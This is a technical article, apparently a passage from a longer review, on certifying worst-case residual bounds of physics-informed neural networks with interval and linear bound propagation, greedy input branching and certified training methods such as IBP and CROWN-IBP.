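On the box with t between 0 and 0.1 and x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u_t in [−1, 0] and u u_x in [0, 1], so it bounds the residual by [−1, 1]. Linear bounds narrow this to [−0.174, 0.174]. For the upper bound, u_t ≤ −0.826x and u ≤ x, and because u_x is at most 1, one of the McCormick planes gives u u_x ≤ u. The residual is therefore at most −0.826x + x = 0.174x, which is at most 0.174.

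Halving the time range tightens the linear bounds to ±0.093. The interval bounds stay at [−1, 1].

Other equations need more enclosures. The Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how the components of an alloy separate, contains u³. Schrödinger's equation contains |u|²u, where u is a complex number whose real and imaginary parts are two outputs of the network. In the Diffusion-Sorption equation, the coefficient of u_xx depends on a fractional power of u.

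### Greedy input branching

Over a whole domain these bounds are usually too loose to be useful, so ∂-CROWN splits the domain where they are worst. The procedure has five steps:

1. Evaluate f_θ at random points and record the smallest and largest values.
2. Bound f_θ over the whole domain, and start a list with this one box and its bounds.
3. Give each box on the list a priority. This is the distance by which its upper bound exceeds the largest sampled value, or the distance by which its lower bound falls below the smallest one, whichever is greater.
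4. Remove the box with the highest priority, cut it into equal pieces, bound f_θ on each piece and add the pieces to the list.
5. Return to step 3 until the budget of splits runs out. The certificate consists of the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound on the list.

With two inputs, the verifier splits a box into four by halving both sides, so every split adds three boxes to the list. The same rule would produce 16 pieces per split with four inputs. Eiras and colleagues suggest unequal splits for such problems.

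The sampled values are not part of the certificate and affect only the order in which the verifier splits the boxes. For the result to be sound, the bounds on each box must be valid, and the pieces of a split box must cover the whole box.

The sample also has limited influence on the order in which the verifier splits boxes. The verifier subtracts the same sampled maximum from every upper bound, so the sample doesn't change which one is highest. It matters only when the verifier compares an upper bound with a lower bound. If the sampled values run from −0.1 to 0.1, a box with bounds [−0.5, 2] has priority 1.9 and a box with bounds [−3, 0.1] has priority 2.9, so the verifier splits the second box first.

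Suppose the sample misses a narrow spike where the residual reaches 4.6. Any box that contains the peak still has a certified upper bound of at least 4.6, so it stays near the top of the list, and the verifier keeps splitting it until it has isolated the spike.

The verifier puts boxes whose bounds already lie within the sampled range at the bottom of its list and does not split them. In the runs for Burgers' and Schrödinger's equations, the bounds were already tight away from the peaks and troughs of the solution, so the verifier made relatively few splits there.

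### Four trained networks

Eiras and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on PINNs for four equations from earlier publications. All four networks use tanh and have two inputs, time and one spatial coordinate. They also considered higher-dimensional problems, including fluid flow in two and three dimensions, but found no training code or trained models for them.

All the experiments ran on a laptop with a 10-core M1 Max processor, with a limit of two million splits for each residual. The sampled values in the table come from a million random points.

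| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Sampled maximum of squared residual | Certified upper bound | Time in seconds | Time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 2.8×10⁵ | 3.2 |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 7.67×10⁻⁴ | 5.55×10⁻³ | 1.2×10⁶ | 14 |
| Allen-Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 6.7×10⁵ | 7.8 |
| Diffusion-Sorption | 7 × 40 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 2.4×10⁶ | 28 |

For Allen-Cahn and Diffusion-Sorption, the certified value is only about 1% above the sampled one, so the true maximum is known to within about 1%. The certified value is 5.7 times the sampled one for Burgers and 7.2 times for Schrödinger. These values are squared residuals, so the largest residual of the Burgers network is between 0.13 and 0.32.

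The initial and boundary conditions needed only 5,000 splits each. Most of these checks took between one and ten minutes, and the longest, the check comparing the slopes of the Schrödinger network at the two ends of its interval, took 40. For Burgers, the certified initial error is at most 0.0016 and the velocity at the two ends is at most 0.001. The squared boundary bounds are 8 and 14 times their sampled values. That ratio is worse than for the residual, but it hardly matters because the errors are so small.

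The residual runs were slow because two million splits require bounds on eight million boxes. For Burgers, each box took about 0.035 seconds. Training the Burgers network took 13 minutes, and certifying it took roughly 350 times as long. The classical solver could have run about 40,000 times during the 28-day Diffusion-Sorption run.

The computation needed to certify a standard PINN is hard to spread over many uses, because the network represents one solution. Changing the initial condition means training and certifying another network.

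Bounds this tight required most of the splits. For Burgers, the certified bound on the squared residual was 13.0 after 130,000 splits and 0.103 after two million. For both Burgers and Schrödinger, the bound came within a factor of ten of the sampled maximum only at around two million splits.

### Why a tighter method can lose

In the 10,000-second comparison on the Burgers network, ∂-CROWN reached a residual bound of 13.0 and auto_LiRPA reached a looser bound of 178, although auto_LiRPA can give tighter bounds on a single box. The auto_LiRPA run completed about 2 splits per second, compared with 13 for ∂-CROWN and 500 for interval bounds.

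A faster method can make up for looser bounds by dividing the domain into more boxes. Halving both sides of a small box typically cuts the error of a linear relaxation by a factor of four, as it does for a McCormick plane. Covering a two-dimensional domain with these smaller boxes takes four times as many. The excess in the bound is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of boxes, so a method that processes seven times as many in the same time can be seven times looser on boxes of a given size and still reach the same bound. By this rough estimate, auto_LiRPA would have had to be about seven times tighter than ∂-CROWN on boxes of the same size to match it.

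The same argument does not apply to interval bounds, because their error typically only halves when the sides of a box halve. Their excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of boxes, so 38 times as many splits reduces it only by a factor of about six. Interval bounds therefore fall further behind as both methods run longer.

Greedy branching makes boxes of very different sizes, so these rates are only a guide. But interval bounds were much looser than ∂-CROWN's even on the initial condition for Burgers' equation, which involves no derivatives and only one varying input. With ten times as many splits in the same 150 seconds, interval propagation gave a bound of 4.1×10⁻³, compared with 2.6×10⁻⁶ for ∂-CROWN.

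The choice of boxes made about as much difference as the choice of propagation method. Eiras and colleagues also ran ∂-CROWN with uniform splitting, which refines the whole domain evenly. In about 10,000 seconds it made 160,000 splits and reached a bound of 151, which is nearly twelve times its bound with greedy splitting and only slightly better than auto_LiRPA's bound with greedy splitting. A uniform grid puts most of its boxes in regions that do not determine the maximum.

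### Using the certificate

The simplest use is an acceptance test. An engineer chooses a tolerance for the squared residual. The network passes if the verifier's highest upper bound drops below the tolerance, and fails if the squared residual at any evaluated point exceeds it. Either result ends the run, so a network that easily meets its tolerance needs far fewer than two million splits. A network whose true maximum is close to the tolerance may still be undecided when time runs out.

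A certificate can also help detect failed training that is easy to miss from the average error. The Allen-Cahn network had a certified squared residual of 10.84, and at the worst sampled point the network differed from a numerical solution by 0.86. Its mean solution error was 0.0079, which would look acceptable for a solution that ranges from −1 to 1.

Proving a failure requires a point where the residual is large, and the best places to look for one are the boxes with the highest upper bounds. Ten thousand random points missed the spike in the Diffusion-Sorption network's residual. Evaluating the network inside those boxes would probably have found it, because they shrink around the spike as the verifier splits them.

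Each box on the list also has its own certificate, so the list could be used to map where the network is reliable. Greedy branching is poorly suited to this because it stops refining a box once other boxes have larger bounds. A region where the residual is tiny may therefore keep a loose bound just below the global maximum. Someone who plans to use the network only in that region should run the verifier on it separately.

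### Residual certificates since 2024

Mukherjee and colleagues certified residuals in 2026 with auto_LiRPA on an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. They divided each two-dimensional domain into a uniform grid of 100 × 100 boxes, bounded the residual on every box and took the largest bound. All their networks except the one for Allen-Cahn were extreme learning machines, which have a single hidden layer (here with 1,600 neurons) with fixed random weights. Only the output weights are trained, by least squares.

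The residuals in this table are not squared.

| Equation | Network | Certified maximum residual | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two-dimensional | 1 × 1,600 | 0.032 | 45 minutes |
| Heat | 1 × 1,600 | 0.0032 | 34 minutes |
| Wave | 1 × 1,600 | 0.000072 | 34 minutes |
| Linear elasticity | 1 × 1,600 | 0.0051 | 80 minutes |
| Allen-Cahn | 8 × 20 | 0.023 | 45 minutes |

For the last two equations, Mukherjee and colleagues print these values in the boundary error column and smaller values, 0.00072 and 0.00066, in the residual column. The columns appear to be swapped in these rows. Their formulas for the solution error reproduce the printed results only if the larger values are the residuals, and the longer running times also fit a two-dimensional check.

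These runs took minutes instead of days mainly because they used 10,000 boxes instead of millions, though each box took longer. For the Allen-Cahn network, which has the same number of layers and neurons as the 2024 Burgers network, each box took about 0.27 seconds on the GPU, nearly eight times as long as ∂-CROWN needed on a laptop. Processing many boxes at once would presumably cut this time sharply.

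The problems were also easier. Most of the exact solutions are products of sines and cosines, sometimes with a decaying factor. The Allen-Cahn problem has a diffusion coefficient of 0.01, a hundred times higher than in the 2024 test, so its solution should have less abrupt transitions. The tables do not include sampled maxima for comparison with the certified residuals, so readers cannot tell from them how much of each certified value is due to looseness in the bound.

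In control engineering, a certified residual can be part of a practical guarantee. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies observers, which estimate the full state of a system from partial measurements. A PINN learns a change of coordinates in which the estimation error would decay to zero on its own if the network satisfied a certain differential equation exactly. A second network converts the estimate back to the original coordinates.

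Berin-Costain and colleagues trained such pairs for two oscillators, repeatedly searching for points with a large residual and training further on them. The PINNs have 8 hidden layers of 100 neurons and 7 of 128, and the equation contains only first derivatives. Using α,β-CROWN, they certified that the residuals are at most 0.00051 and 0.0077.

The estimate is guaranteed to eventually stay within 0.18 of the true state. The residual accounts for 0.12 of this bound, even though it looks negligible, because the second network can amplify errors by a factor of up to 236. Errors in translating back account for the other 0.06.

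The region again has to consist of boxes. For one oscillator, a single box encloses every trajectory from the chosen starting states. The other oscillator settles into a repeating cycle, so many small boxes cover the area around that cycle.

*TorchLean* (2026) brings residual bounds for a Burgers PINN into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

Integrals of the residual, which measure its average size, are worth certifying as well as its maximum, and Gründler and colleagues bound them. Every box contributes to an integral, so splitting only the worst box is inefficient. They instead use Dörfler marking, a rule from finite-element methods. Each round splits a group of boxes that together account for a fixed share of the total uncertainty.

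The mean squared residual can be small even when the network badly violates the equation somewhere in the domain. A squared residual of 21 on one part in 100,000 of the domain adds only about 0.0002 to the mean. Whether such a violation is acceptable depends on what the solution is for.

Hsiang and colleagues certified residuals of neural operators in under ten minutes per equation on an NVIDIA B300 GPU. For Burgers' equation, with a viscosity about three times higher than in the PINN tests, they showed in 378 seconds that the root-mean-square residual is at most 0.270. The certified lower and upper bounds differ by only 0.0035, so the upper bound is close to the true value.

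The method was also applied to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system with a fourth derivative. The operator predicts the state a short time ahead, and each prediction became the next input, 25 times in all. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps. Between steps 9 and 11 the prediction developed sharp features and the residual rose to about 100,000, although the predicted values still looked moderate. The upper and lower bounds on the maximum residual stayed within 4% of each other throughout, so the jump came from a failure of the model and not from loose bounds.

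## What makes a residual certificate tight or loose

A certified bound on a residual is the true maximum plus some slack. For the Allen-Cahn and Diffusion-Sorption networks, the slack was at most about 1% of the bound. For the Burgers and Schrödinger networks it may have been more than half, although Eiras and colleagues used the same method and the same number of splits on all four. Several causes of slack act together in a real network, so it is easier to start with a function whose residual is known.

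### A residual that is exactly zero

The function u = exp(−t) solves u′ + u = 0. Its residual r = u′ + u is zero everywhere, so any certified bound above zero is entirely slack.

On [0, 0.1], u falls from 1 to 0.905 and u′ rises from −1 to −0.905. Interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and certifies only that |r| ≤ 0.095. This bound covers the case u = 1 and u′ = −0.905, although the first value occurs at t = 0 and the second at t = 0.1.

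Linear bounds keep track of t. The curve is convex, so its chord lies above it and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it:

0.9988 − 0.9512t ≤ u ≤ 1 − 0.9516t.

The same two lines with their signs reversed enclose u′. Adding the upper line for u to the upper line for u′ gives

r ≤ 0.0012 − 0.0004t,

and the lower bound is the mirror image, so |r| ≤ 0.0012. This is about 80 times tighter than the interval bound. The downward trend of u cancels the upward trend of u′, and only the curvature remains, which a straight line cannot follow.

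A verifier that substituted −u for u′ would get a residual bound of exactly zero. In a tanh network, u depends on tanh, u_x on tanh′ and u_xx on tanh″. A linear bound verifier bounds each of these functions with separate lines, so even a perfect solution would get a positive residual bound.

The slack depends on the width h of the piece. Intervals certify 1 − exp(−h), which is close to h when h is small. For the lines, suppose the curve is a parabola ½M(t − m)² around the midpoint m. The tangent at m is the horizontal axis, and the chord is horizontal at height ½M(h/2)², so the two lines are Mh²/8 apart. Here the second derivative M is at most 1, so the gap is at most h²/8, which is 0.00125 for h = 0.1.

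Another way to preserve the cancellation is to evaluate the whole residual at the midpoint, where it is exactly zero, and bound only its slope. Interval arithmetic puts r′ = u″ + u′ between −0.095 and 0.095, so |r| cannot exceed 0.05 × 0.095 = 0.0048 anywhere on the piece. Haugen and colleagues' method uses the same principle, expanding around the centre of each box. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) likewise uses local estimates of the Hessian to give checkable conditions for a pointwise residual bound, for two equations from control theory.

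Parabolic bounds would be even tighter, because the second-order Taylor polynomials of u and u′ at the midpoint cancel exactly and their remainders add up to at most h³/24.

The table shows how many equal pieces each method needs to certify |r| ≤ 0.001 on [0, 1]. The last two columns give the square and fourth power of that number, as a rough guide to problems with two and four inputs.

| Enclosure | Slack for width h | Pieces, one input | Two inputs | Four inputs |
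|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | h | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| Midpoint value and interval slope | h²/2 | 23 | 529 | 280,000 |
| Chord and midpoint tangent | h²/8 | 12 | 144 | 21,000 |
| Parabolas | h³/24 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

Similar rates hold for networks. Gründler and colleagues prove that the width of a network's output interval is at most a constant times the width of the input box, if the enclosure of the activation has the same property. Halving every side of the box halves this bound. Entesari and Fazlyab give three bounds that use successively more derivatives, with error terms proportional to ε, ε² and ε³.

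Linear bounds, which are much easier to maximise than sums of parabolas, still need far fewer pieces than intervals.

### More inputs

Linear bounds need about 10^(d/2) times as many boxes to reduce the slack tenfold with d inputs. That is 10 times as many for two inputs, 32 for three and 100 for four. Interval bounds need 10^d times as many, or 10,000 for four inputs.

The two million splits in each ∂-CROWN run leave about six million boxes. If the boxes were all the same size, they would divide each side of the domain into about 2,450 intervals in two dimensions, but only about 50 in four.

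Faster hardware also helps less as the number of inputs grows. If a GPU let a verifier process 1,000 times as many boxes in the same time, the slack of linear bounds would fall by a factor of 1,000 with two inputs, 32 with four and 10 with six.

These estimates assume that every direction needs equally fine cuts, which is often false. The steep front in the Burgers solution stays at x = 0, so the boxes need to be narrow in x much more than in t. Halving the domain ten times in x alone produces 1,024 strips, while halving it ten times in both x and t produces more than a million boxes that are no narrower in x. ∂-CROWN halves both sides, though Eiras and colleagues suggest that sampled values or a learned rule could guide unequal splits. The saving for Burgers' equation would be smaller than this, because the front also changes with time.

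### How error grows with depth

In a deep network, the slack from one layer passes through all the layers after it. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, derives a limit on the total for relaxations whose upper and lower lines are parallel, like those of Fast-Lin. If g⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the vertical gaps between the two lines at each neuron of layer k, the final bound differs from the true extreme by at most

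Σₖ |A⁽ᵏ⁾| g⁽ᵏ⁾,

where A⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the coefficients of that layer's outputs after backward substitution. The absolute values matter because gaps never cancel. A neuron with coefficient −5 contributes as much slack as one with coefficient +5.

Tang then considers ReLU networks in which every layer has d neurons, every bias is zero and every weight is d⁻ᵖ. Each layer multiplies an error shared by all its inputs by d × d⁻ᵖ, so the error vanishes with depth if p > 1 and grows without limit if p < 1. With 20 neurons per layer, the threshold p = 1 corresponds to a weight of 0.05. Over eight layers, weights of 0.037 would shrink the error by a factor of about 11, and weights of 0.067 would enlarge it by about the same factor.

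This result needs careful interpretation because all the weights in the construction are positive. The network's output therefore grows or shrinks at the same rate as the error, so the relative slack does not change with depth.

Real networks have weights of both signs, and their relative slack can grow. In layers of 20 neurons with random weights of typical size 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, positive and negative terms largely cancel in each sum, so the neurons' values stay about the same size from layer to layer. But each layer multiplies interval widths by the sum of the absolute weights, which averages about 3.6 per neuron. The Burgers network has seven 20 × 20 weight matrices between its hidden layers, which would widen the intervals by a factor of 3.6⁷, or almost 8,000. This overstates the growth in a tanh network, since the slope of tanh is at most 1 and its output stays between −1 and 1, although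 an interval that fills that range gives no useful information.

Measurements on other networks show the same growth. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) found that interval widths grew exponentially with depth in a deep, narrow network, and that removing weights or neurons suppressed the growth. Hsiang and colleagues report exponential growth for neural operators when the input function is uncertain.

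Methods that need more computation, such as semidefinite relaxation, reduce the problem but do not remove it. Semidefinite relaxation constrains products of neuron values jointly. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) tested it on digit classifiers with four, six and nine hidden layers. The relaxation became loose beyond six layers without pre-activation bounds, but with them it stayed much tighter than linear programming at all three depths.

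Spending more computation on the later layers therefore makes sense. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) compared pre-activation bounds that take different amounts of computation. The simplest ones worked as well as the others on shallow networks, but on deeper networks the weaker bounds tended to perform worse than the strong ones. The paper suggests using simple bounds for the first layers and the strongest for the last.

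Substituting further back through the network usually tightens a bound, but Tang constructs ReLU networks where it makes the bound arbitrarily looser, because the later layers amplify the error from relaxing the first layer. A bound that starts from the intervals after the first layer avoids this error, so keeping the tighter of the two bounds prevents the loosening.

### Derivatives and steep fronts

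The formula Mh²/8 also explains why derivatives are harder to bound than the network's output. M is the largest second derivative, in absolute value, of the quantity the lines enclose. For u, M is the largest value of |u_xx|, but for u_xx it is the largest value of |u_xxxx|, the fourth derivative.

For a single neuron tanh(wx), the nth derivative contains the factor wⁿ. Doubling w multiplies the slack by 4 for u, 8 for u_x and 16 for u_xx. Restoring the original slack for u_xx then requires boxes a quarter as wide.

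In Burgers' equation, the solution itself requires large weights. For the stationary front −tanh(157x), the second derivative of the viscous term (0.01/π)u_xx reaches 7.9 million. Keeping the slack in this one term below 0.1 requires boxes about 0.0003 wide at the front. Covering the interval from x = −1 to x = 1 with boxes of that width would take about 6,300 boxes, while two would be enough for the smooth initial velocity −sin(πx).

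Most of those 6,300 boxes are unnecessary, because the front occupies only a few hundredths of the domain. If each box is as wide as the local curvature allows, roughly 60 are enough. This is why greedy splitting did so much better than uniform splitting on the Burgers network.

Products add slack through the McCormick error and because any error in one factor is multiplied by the other. At the front, u_x reaches 157, so an error of 0.001 in the bound on u adds about 0.16 to the bound on u u_x, more than the largest residual found by sampling (0.134).

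Cancellation also matters most at the front. The convective term u u_x and the viscous term each reach about 60 there, and in an exact stationary solution they cancel completely. Bounding each term separately to within 1% would add 1.2 to the residual bound. The certified bound for the whole residual is only 0.32, so ∂-CROWN must have preserved most of the cancellation.

Some networks have large weights that the solution does not need. Suppose a network computes

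50 tanh(x) − 49 tanh(x)

with two separate neurons. The result is just tanh(x), which is at most 0.76 on [0, 1]. A verifier that draws its lines from the chord and the midpoint tangent gets an upper bound of 5.45, because it multiplies the upper line by 50 and the lower line by 49. Intervals give 38. A single neuron computing the same function would get 0.85 from the same kind of lines. Optimising the slopes would help here, but it cannot remove the limit on relaxing each neuron separately.

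High derivative order is less of a problem for Hsiang and colleagues' neural operators, because a fixed input function leaves little uncertainty for each differentiation to amplify.

### Measuring the gap

The gap between a certified bound and the largest sampled value overstates the slack unless the sample happened to include the worst point.

A certificate can look much looser when it is compared with the maximum over a smaller sample. For the Burgers network, the certified squared residual was 5.7 times the maximum over a million points, but it would be 84 times the maximum over ten thousand points. For Diffusion-Sorption, the same change in sample size would raise the ratio from 1.01 to about 19,000.

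Squaring also affects the ratio. If a bound on the residual is twice the true value, its square is four times the true squared residual. The published values are squared residuals, so the table gives their square roots.

| Network | Sampled maximum | Certified bound | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.134 | 0.321 | 2.4 | 0.187 |
| Schrödinger | 0.028 | 0.074 | 2.7 | 0.047 |
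| Allen-Cahn | 3.280 | 3.292 | 1.004 | 0.012 |
| Diffusion-Sorption | 4.592 | 4.620 | 1.006 | 0.027 |

The last two certificates are 0.4% and 0.6% above the sampled maximum, while the first two are 140% and 170% above it. The absolute gaps are much closer together, and Schrödinger's is less than twice that of Diffusion-Sorption. Much of the contrast in percentages comes from the size of the residuals. If the Diffusion-Sorption certificate had the same absolute gap as the Burgers one, 0.187, it would be only 4% above the sampled maximum.

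The robustness tests of Hsiang and colleagues contain a similar case. They changed the input of several neural operators by up to 0.001 and compared the certified range of the output with the sampled range. The bound for the Helmholtz equation had an excess width of 0.037, about 100 times that for the one-dimensional Poisson equation, but its ratio of certified to sampled range was lower, at 1.37 compared with 4.9. The Helmholtz operator amplifies small changes strongly, which makes the true range large and brings the ratio closer to 1.

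The drawback of differences is that they depend on the units and scale of each equation. A gap of 0.05 may be negligible for one equation and unacceptable for another. For an engineer with a fixed tolerance, the useful comparison is between the gap and that tolerance. If the residual must stay below 0.5, the Burgers certificate is tight enough. If the limit is 0.2, the certificate can't show whether the residual stays within it, because the sampled maximum is below 0.2 and the certified bound is above it.

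A certified lower bound on the maximum residual does not depend on sampling. If a verifier proves that the residual is at least 3 throughout some box, the maximum is at least 3. Hsiang and colleagues report both upper and lower bounds for residuals with a fixed input. For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, they showed that the largest residual is between 2.934 and 2.935. Because the bounds are nearly equal, the large value comes from the model and not from a loose certificate.

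### Whether ∂-CROWN's bounds are tight

Eiras and colleagues call their upper bounds tight because the bounds cover the whole domain and are still close to the largest values found by dense sampling. They acknowledge that the bounds on each individual box are relatively loose, so the method needs many splits and a lot of time. They expect looser bounds for higher-order equations, and for problems with more inputs if those problems need larger networks.

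The published results for Burgers fit the theory that slack is proportional to h², though two data points are weak evidence. The certified residual fell from 3.61 after 130,000 splits to 0.321 after two million. Subtracting the sampled maximum of 0.134 leaves an excess of 3.47 in the first case and 0.187 in the second. The excess fell by a factor of 19 while the number of splits rose by a factor of 15. In two dimensions, slack proportional to h² would fall by a factor of about 15. If the true maximum is above the sampled one, the actual excess fell by an even larger factor.

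The same rate gives a rough estimate of how much tightness the hybrid scheme loses on each box. Extrapolated back to 19,000 splits, ∂-CROWN's excess would be about 24. The slower auto_LiRPA reached a residual bound of 13.3 with that many splits, so its bounds were probably about twice as tight for the same number of boxes. They needed to be seven times as tight for it to match ∂-CROWN.

Interval arithmetic would take much longer. After five million splits, it had certified a residual of 53. Its slack shrinks only in proportion to h, so reaching 0.32 would take around 400 billion splits, or about 25 years at 500 splits per second.

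It may seem odd that the two networks with the worst residuals received the tightest certificates. The way branch and bound converges near a peak offers a likely explanation. Suppose the residual near its maximum has the form

1 − x² − y²,

and sampling has already found the value 1 at the top. The verifier can ignore any box whose upper bound is below 1. If the slack on a box of width h is h²/8, as for lines, it must keep only boxes within about 0.35h of the top. This is a handful of boxes at any scale, so a few more splits are enough to reduce the slack by a factor of four.

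When the slack is h, as it is for intervals, every box within √h of the top must be kept. These boxes fill a disc of area about πh, and each box has area h², so there are about π/h of them. When h is 0.001, that is about 3,100 boxes, and each halving of h doubles the number.

Linear bounds converge very quickly once the verifier has narrowed the search to the residual's peak. To get there, it must reduce the slack everywhere else to less than the peak's height above its surroundings. The Diffusion-Sorption residual reached 4.6 in a tiny region, while ten thousand random points elsewhere gave at most 0.033. The verifier could ignore most of the domain once its bounds there fell below 4.6. For the Burgers network, the bounds had to fall below about 0.13, including along the steep front.

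An accurate PINN is therefore harder to certify tightly than an inaccurate one. If a better-trained Burgers network had a tenth of the residual but similar weights, keeping the same ratio between the certificate and the true maximum would take about ten times as many boxes. A network with four inputs would need about 100 times as many.

The claim that the certificates are tight holds with little qualification for the Allen-Cahn and Diffusion-Sorption networks. For Burgers and Schrödinger, the certificates leave the maximum residual uncertain by factors of 2.4 and 2.7, respectively. Some of that uncertainty may come from the sampling rather than from ∂-CROWN. A local search for larger residuals, starting from the sampled points with the largest ones, would help show how much. If the sampled Burgers maximum is the true one, certifying it to within 10% would take about 28 million splits, or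 about 45 days on the same laptop. The bounds are not tight on a single large box, and Eiras and colleagues do not claim that they are.

### Causes, symptoms and remedies

The remedy for a loose certificate depends on where its slack comes from, and a verifier's intermediate bounds often show this.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide boxes | The bound falls quickly as the number of splits rises | Split further, starting with the worst boxes |
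| Lost cancellation between terms | The residual's range is about as wide as the ranges of its terms added together | Keep bounds linear until the terms are added, or expand the whole residual around the box's centre |
| Depth | Pre-activation ranges widen from layer to layer | Compute stronger bounds for the later layers, or use a shallower network |
| Derivative order | Bounds on u are tight, but those on u_xx are loose on the same box | Fit lines closely to tanh′ and tanh″, and use narrower boxes |
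| Large weights that cancel | Bounds are loose even where the solution is smooth | Train or prune the network to have smaller weights |
| Steep solution features | Splits concentrate in a narrow strip | Split greedily, and cut across the strip's narrow direction |
| Products | Slack is largest where one factor is large | Tighten the bounds on the other factor |
| Many inputs | Doubling the number of boxes barely lowers the bound | Split only the inputs that matter most, or use higher-order enclosures |

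## Training networks so that they can be certified

A certified bound is the true worst case plus slack, and training can change either one. For example, merging the two neurons in 50 tanh(x) − 49 tanh(x) into tanh(x) lowers the certified maximum on [0, 1] from 5.45 to 0.86. The function stays the same, so only the slack has shrunk. An ordinary training loss is equal for the two versions because it depends only on the function the network computes.

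Training can also improve the worst case without removing the slack in the bound. Adversarial training searches for the worst input near each training example and trains the network on that input. This often makes image classifiers harder to fool, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) confirms that the share of images a verifier can certify usually stays low.

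Comparing sampled and certified values helps to distinguish a fall in the true worst case from a reduction in slack. If the new network's certified bound is below the old network's sampled maximum, the true worst case has certainly fallen. If the certified bound falls but the sampled maximum stays the same, the slack has probably shrunk.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training adds a computed bound to the training loss. For an image x₀ of class y, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to compute a list m of lower bounds on how far the score of class y exceeds each other score when the image changes slightly. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* gives their loss as

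κ L(g(x₀), y) + (1 − κ) L(−m, y),

where L is the usual classification loss and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures accuracy on the image itself, and the second measures how well the verifier can certify it. The bound is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can improve it by changing the worst case, the slack or both.

IBP bounds are very loose early in training, which makes the training unstable. CROWN-IBP therefore starts with its own tighter bound and gradually changes to the IBP bound:

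m = (1 − β) m_IBP + β m_CROWN-IBP,

with β falling from 1 to 0. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid.

Most ReLU neurons die during this kind of training, meaning their input stays below zero and they always output zero. A dead neuron has no relaxation error, but it also contributes nothing to the network's output. The same paper proposes replacing ReLU with a ramp function that has adjustable parameters, which keeps more neurons in use.

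### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds make better training targets. They trained the same handwritten-digit classifier with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of its range. The tightness score in the table comes from a network with ordinary training, and a higher score means tighter bounds.

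| Relaxation | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the change to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin and equivalents | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP, the loosest method, produced the best network. It also did best in four of the other five combinations of dataset and architecture, and was less than a percentage point behind the best method in the remaining one.

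The result arises because gradient descent fails to find networks suited to tight bounds, not because no such networks exist. The relaxation hBox treats neurons whose input bounds straddle zero as IBP does, but keeps exact linear relations elsewhere, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for IBP.

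Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons for this failure. The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. An example is the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For w slightly below zero, CROWN's smallest-area rule uses the lower line 0, and the certified minimum is 1. For w slightly above zero, it uses the line x + w, and the certified minimum drops to about 0. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect this drop. The true minimum and the IBP bound are both 1 in either case.

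CROWN's lines for tanh can also jump as the input range changes. For a neuron with input range [l, 1], the upper line's value at the right end is close to 1.00 when l is just below zero, but 0.86 when l is just above zero and CROWN uses the midpoint tangent. A PINN trained on CROWN bounds might therefore have similar difficulties, although the experiments covered only ReLU classifiers.

The second reason is the bounds' sensitivity to the weights. If the first-layer weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's chord has slope u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on δ, so CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, and their degree rises with each layer. For two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the degree can reach 2,400. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

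Looseness alone does not help training. Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals in IBP before every ReLU and certified 85% of images with almost no widening, 80% when they moved each end by 1, and 13% when they moved it by 5. A slightly tighter version with a few jumps did better than the smooth one, but a version with many jumps did much worse. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually harmed another, and no modified version beat IBP.

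This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle how much each property contributes. Jovanović and colleagues say that may depend on the dataset and network. The paradox also applies to training with a single relaxation. CROWN-IBP, which gradually changes to IBP during training, often beats IBP alone.

Five years later, IBP is still the usual way to compute bounds during training, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Recent methods combine it with adversarial training and use branch and bound to compute tighter bounds after training.

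### A PINN trained on adversarial points

Eiras and colleagues tested physics-informed adversarial training on Burgers' equation, starting from a network that had already had 6,000 steps of ordinary training. The method moves each collocation point by up to 0.05, in five gradient steps that increase the residual, and then trains the network at the new location. The loss contains no certified bound, so any reduction in slack is a side effect.

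The largest squared residual in a million samples was 0.0036, compared with 0.018 for the standard network. The certified bound was 0.0239 after 125,000 splits, compared with 0.103 after two million splits for the standard network. The next table gives the square roots of the published values, so all its errors are unsquared.

| Error | Standard, sampled | Standard, certified | Adversarial, sampled | Adversarial, certified |
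|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.134 | 0.321 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| Initial condition | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 | 0.0029 |
| Boundary at x = −1 | 0.00028 | 0.00081 | 0.00048 | 0.00058 |
| Boundary at x = 1 | 0.00026 | 0.00097 | 0.00029 | 0.00037 |

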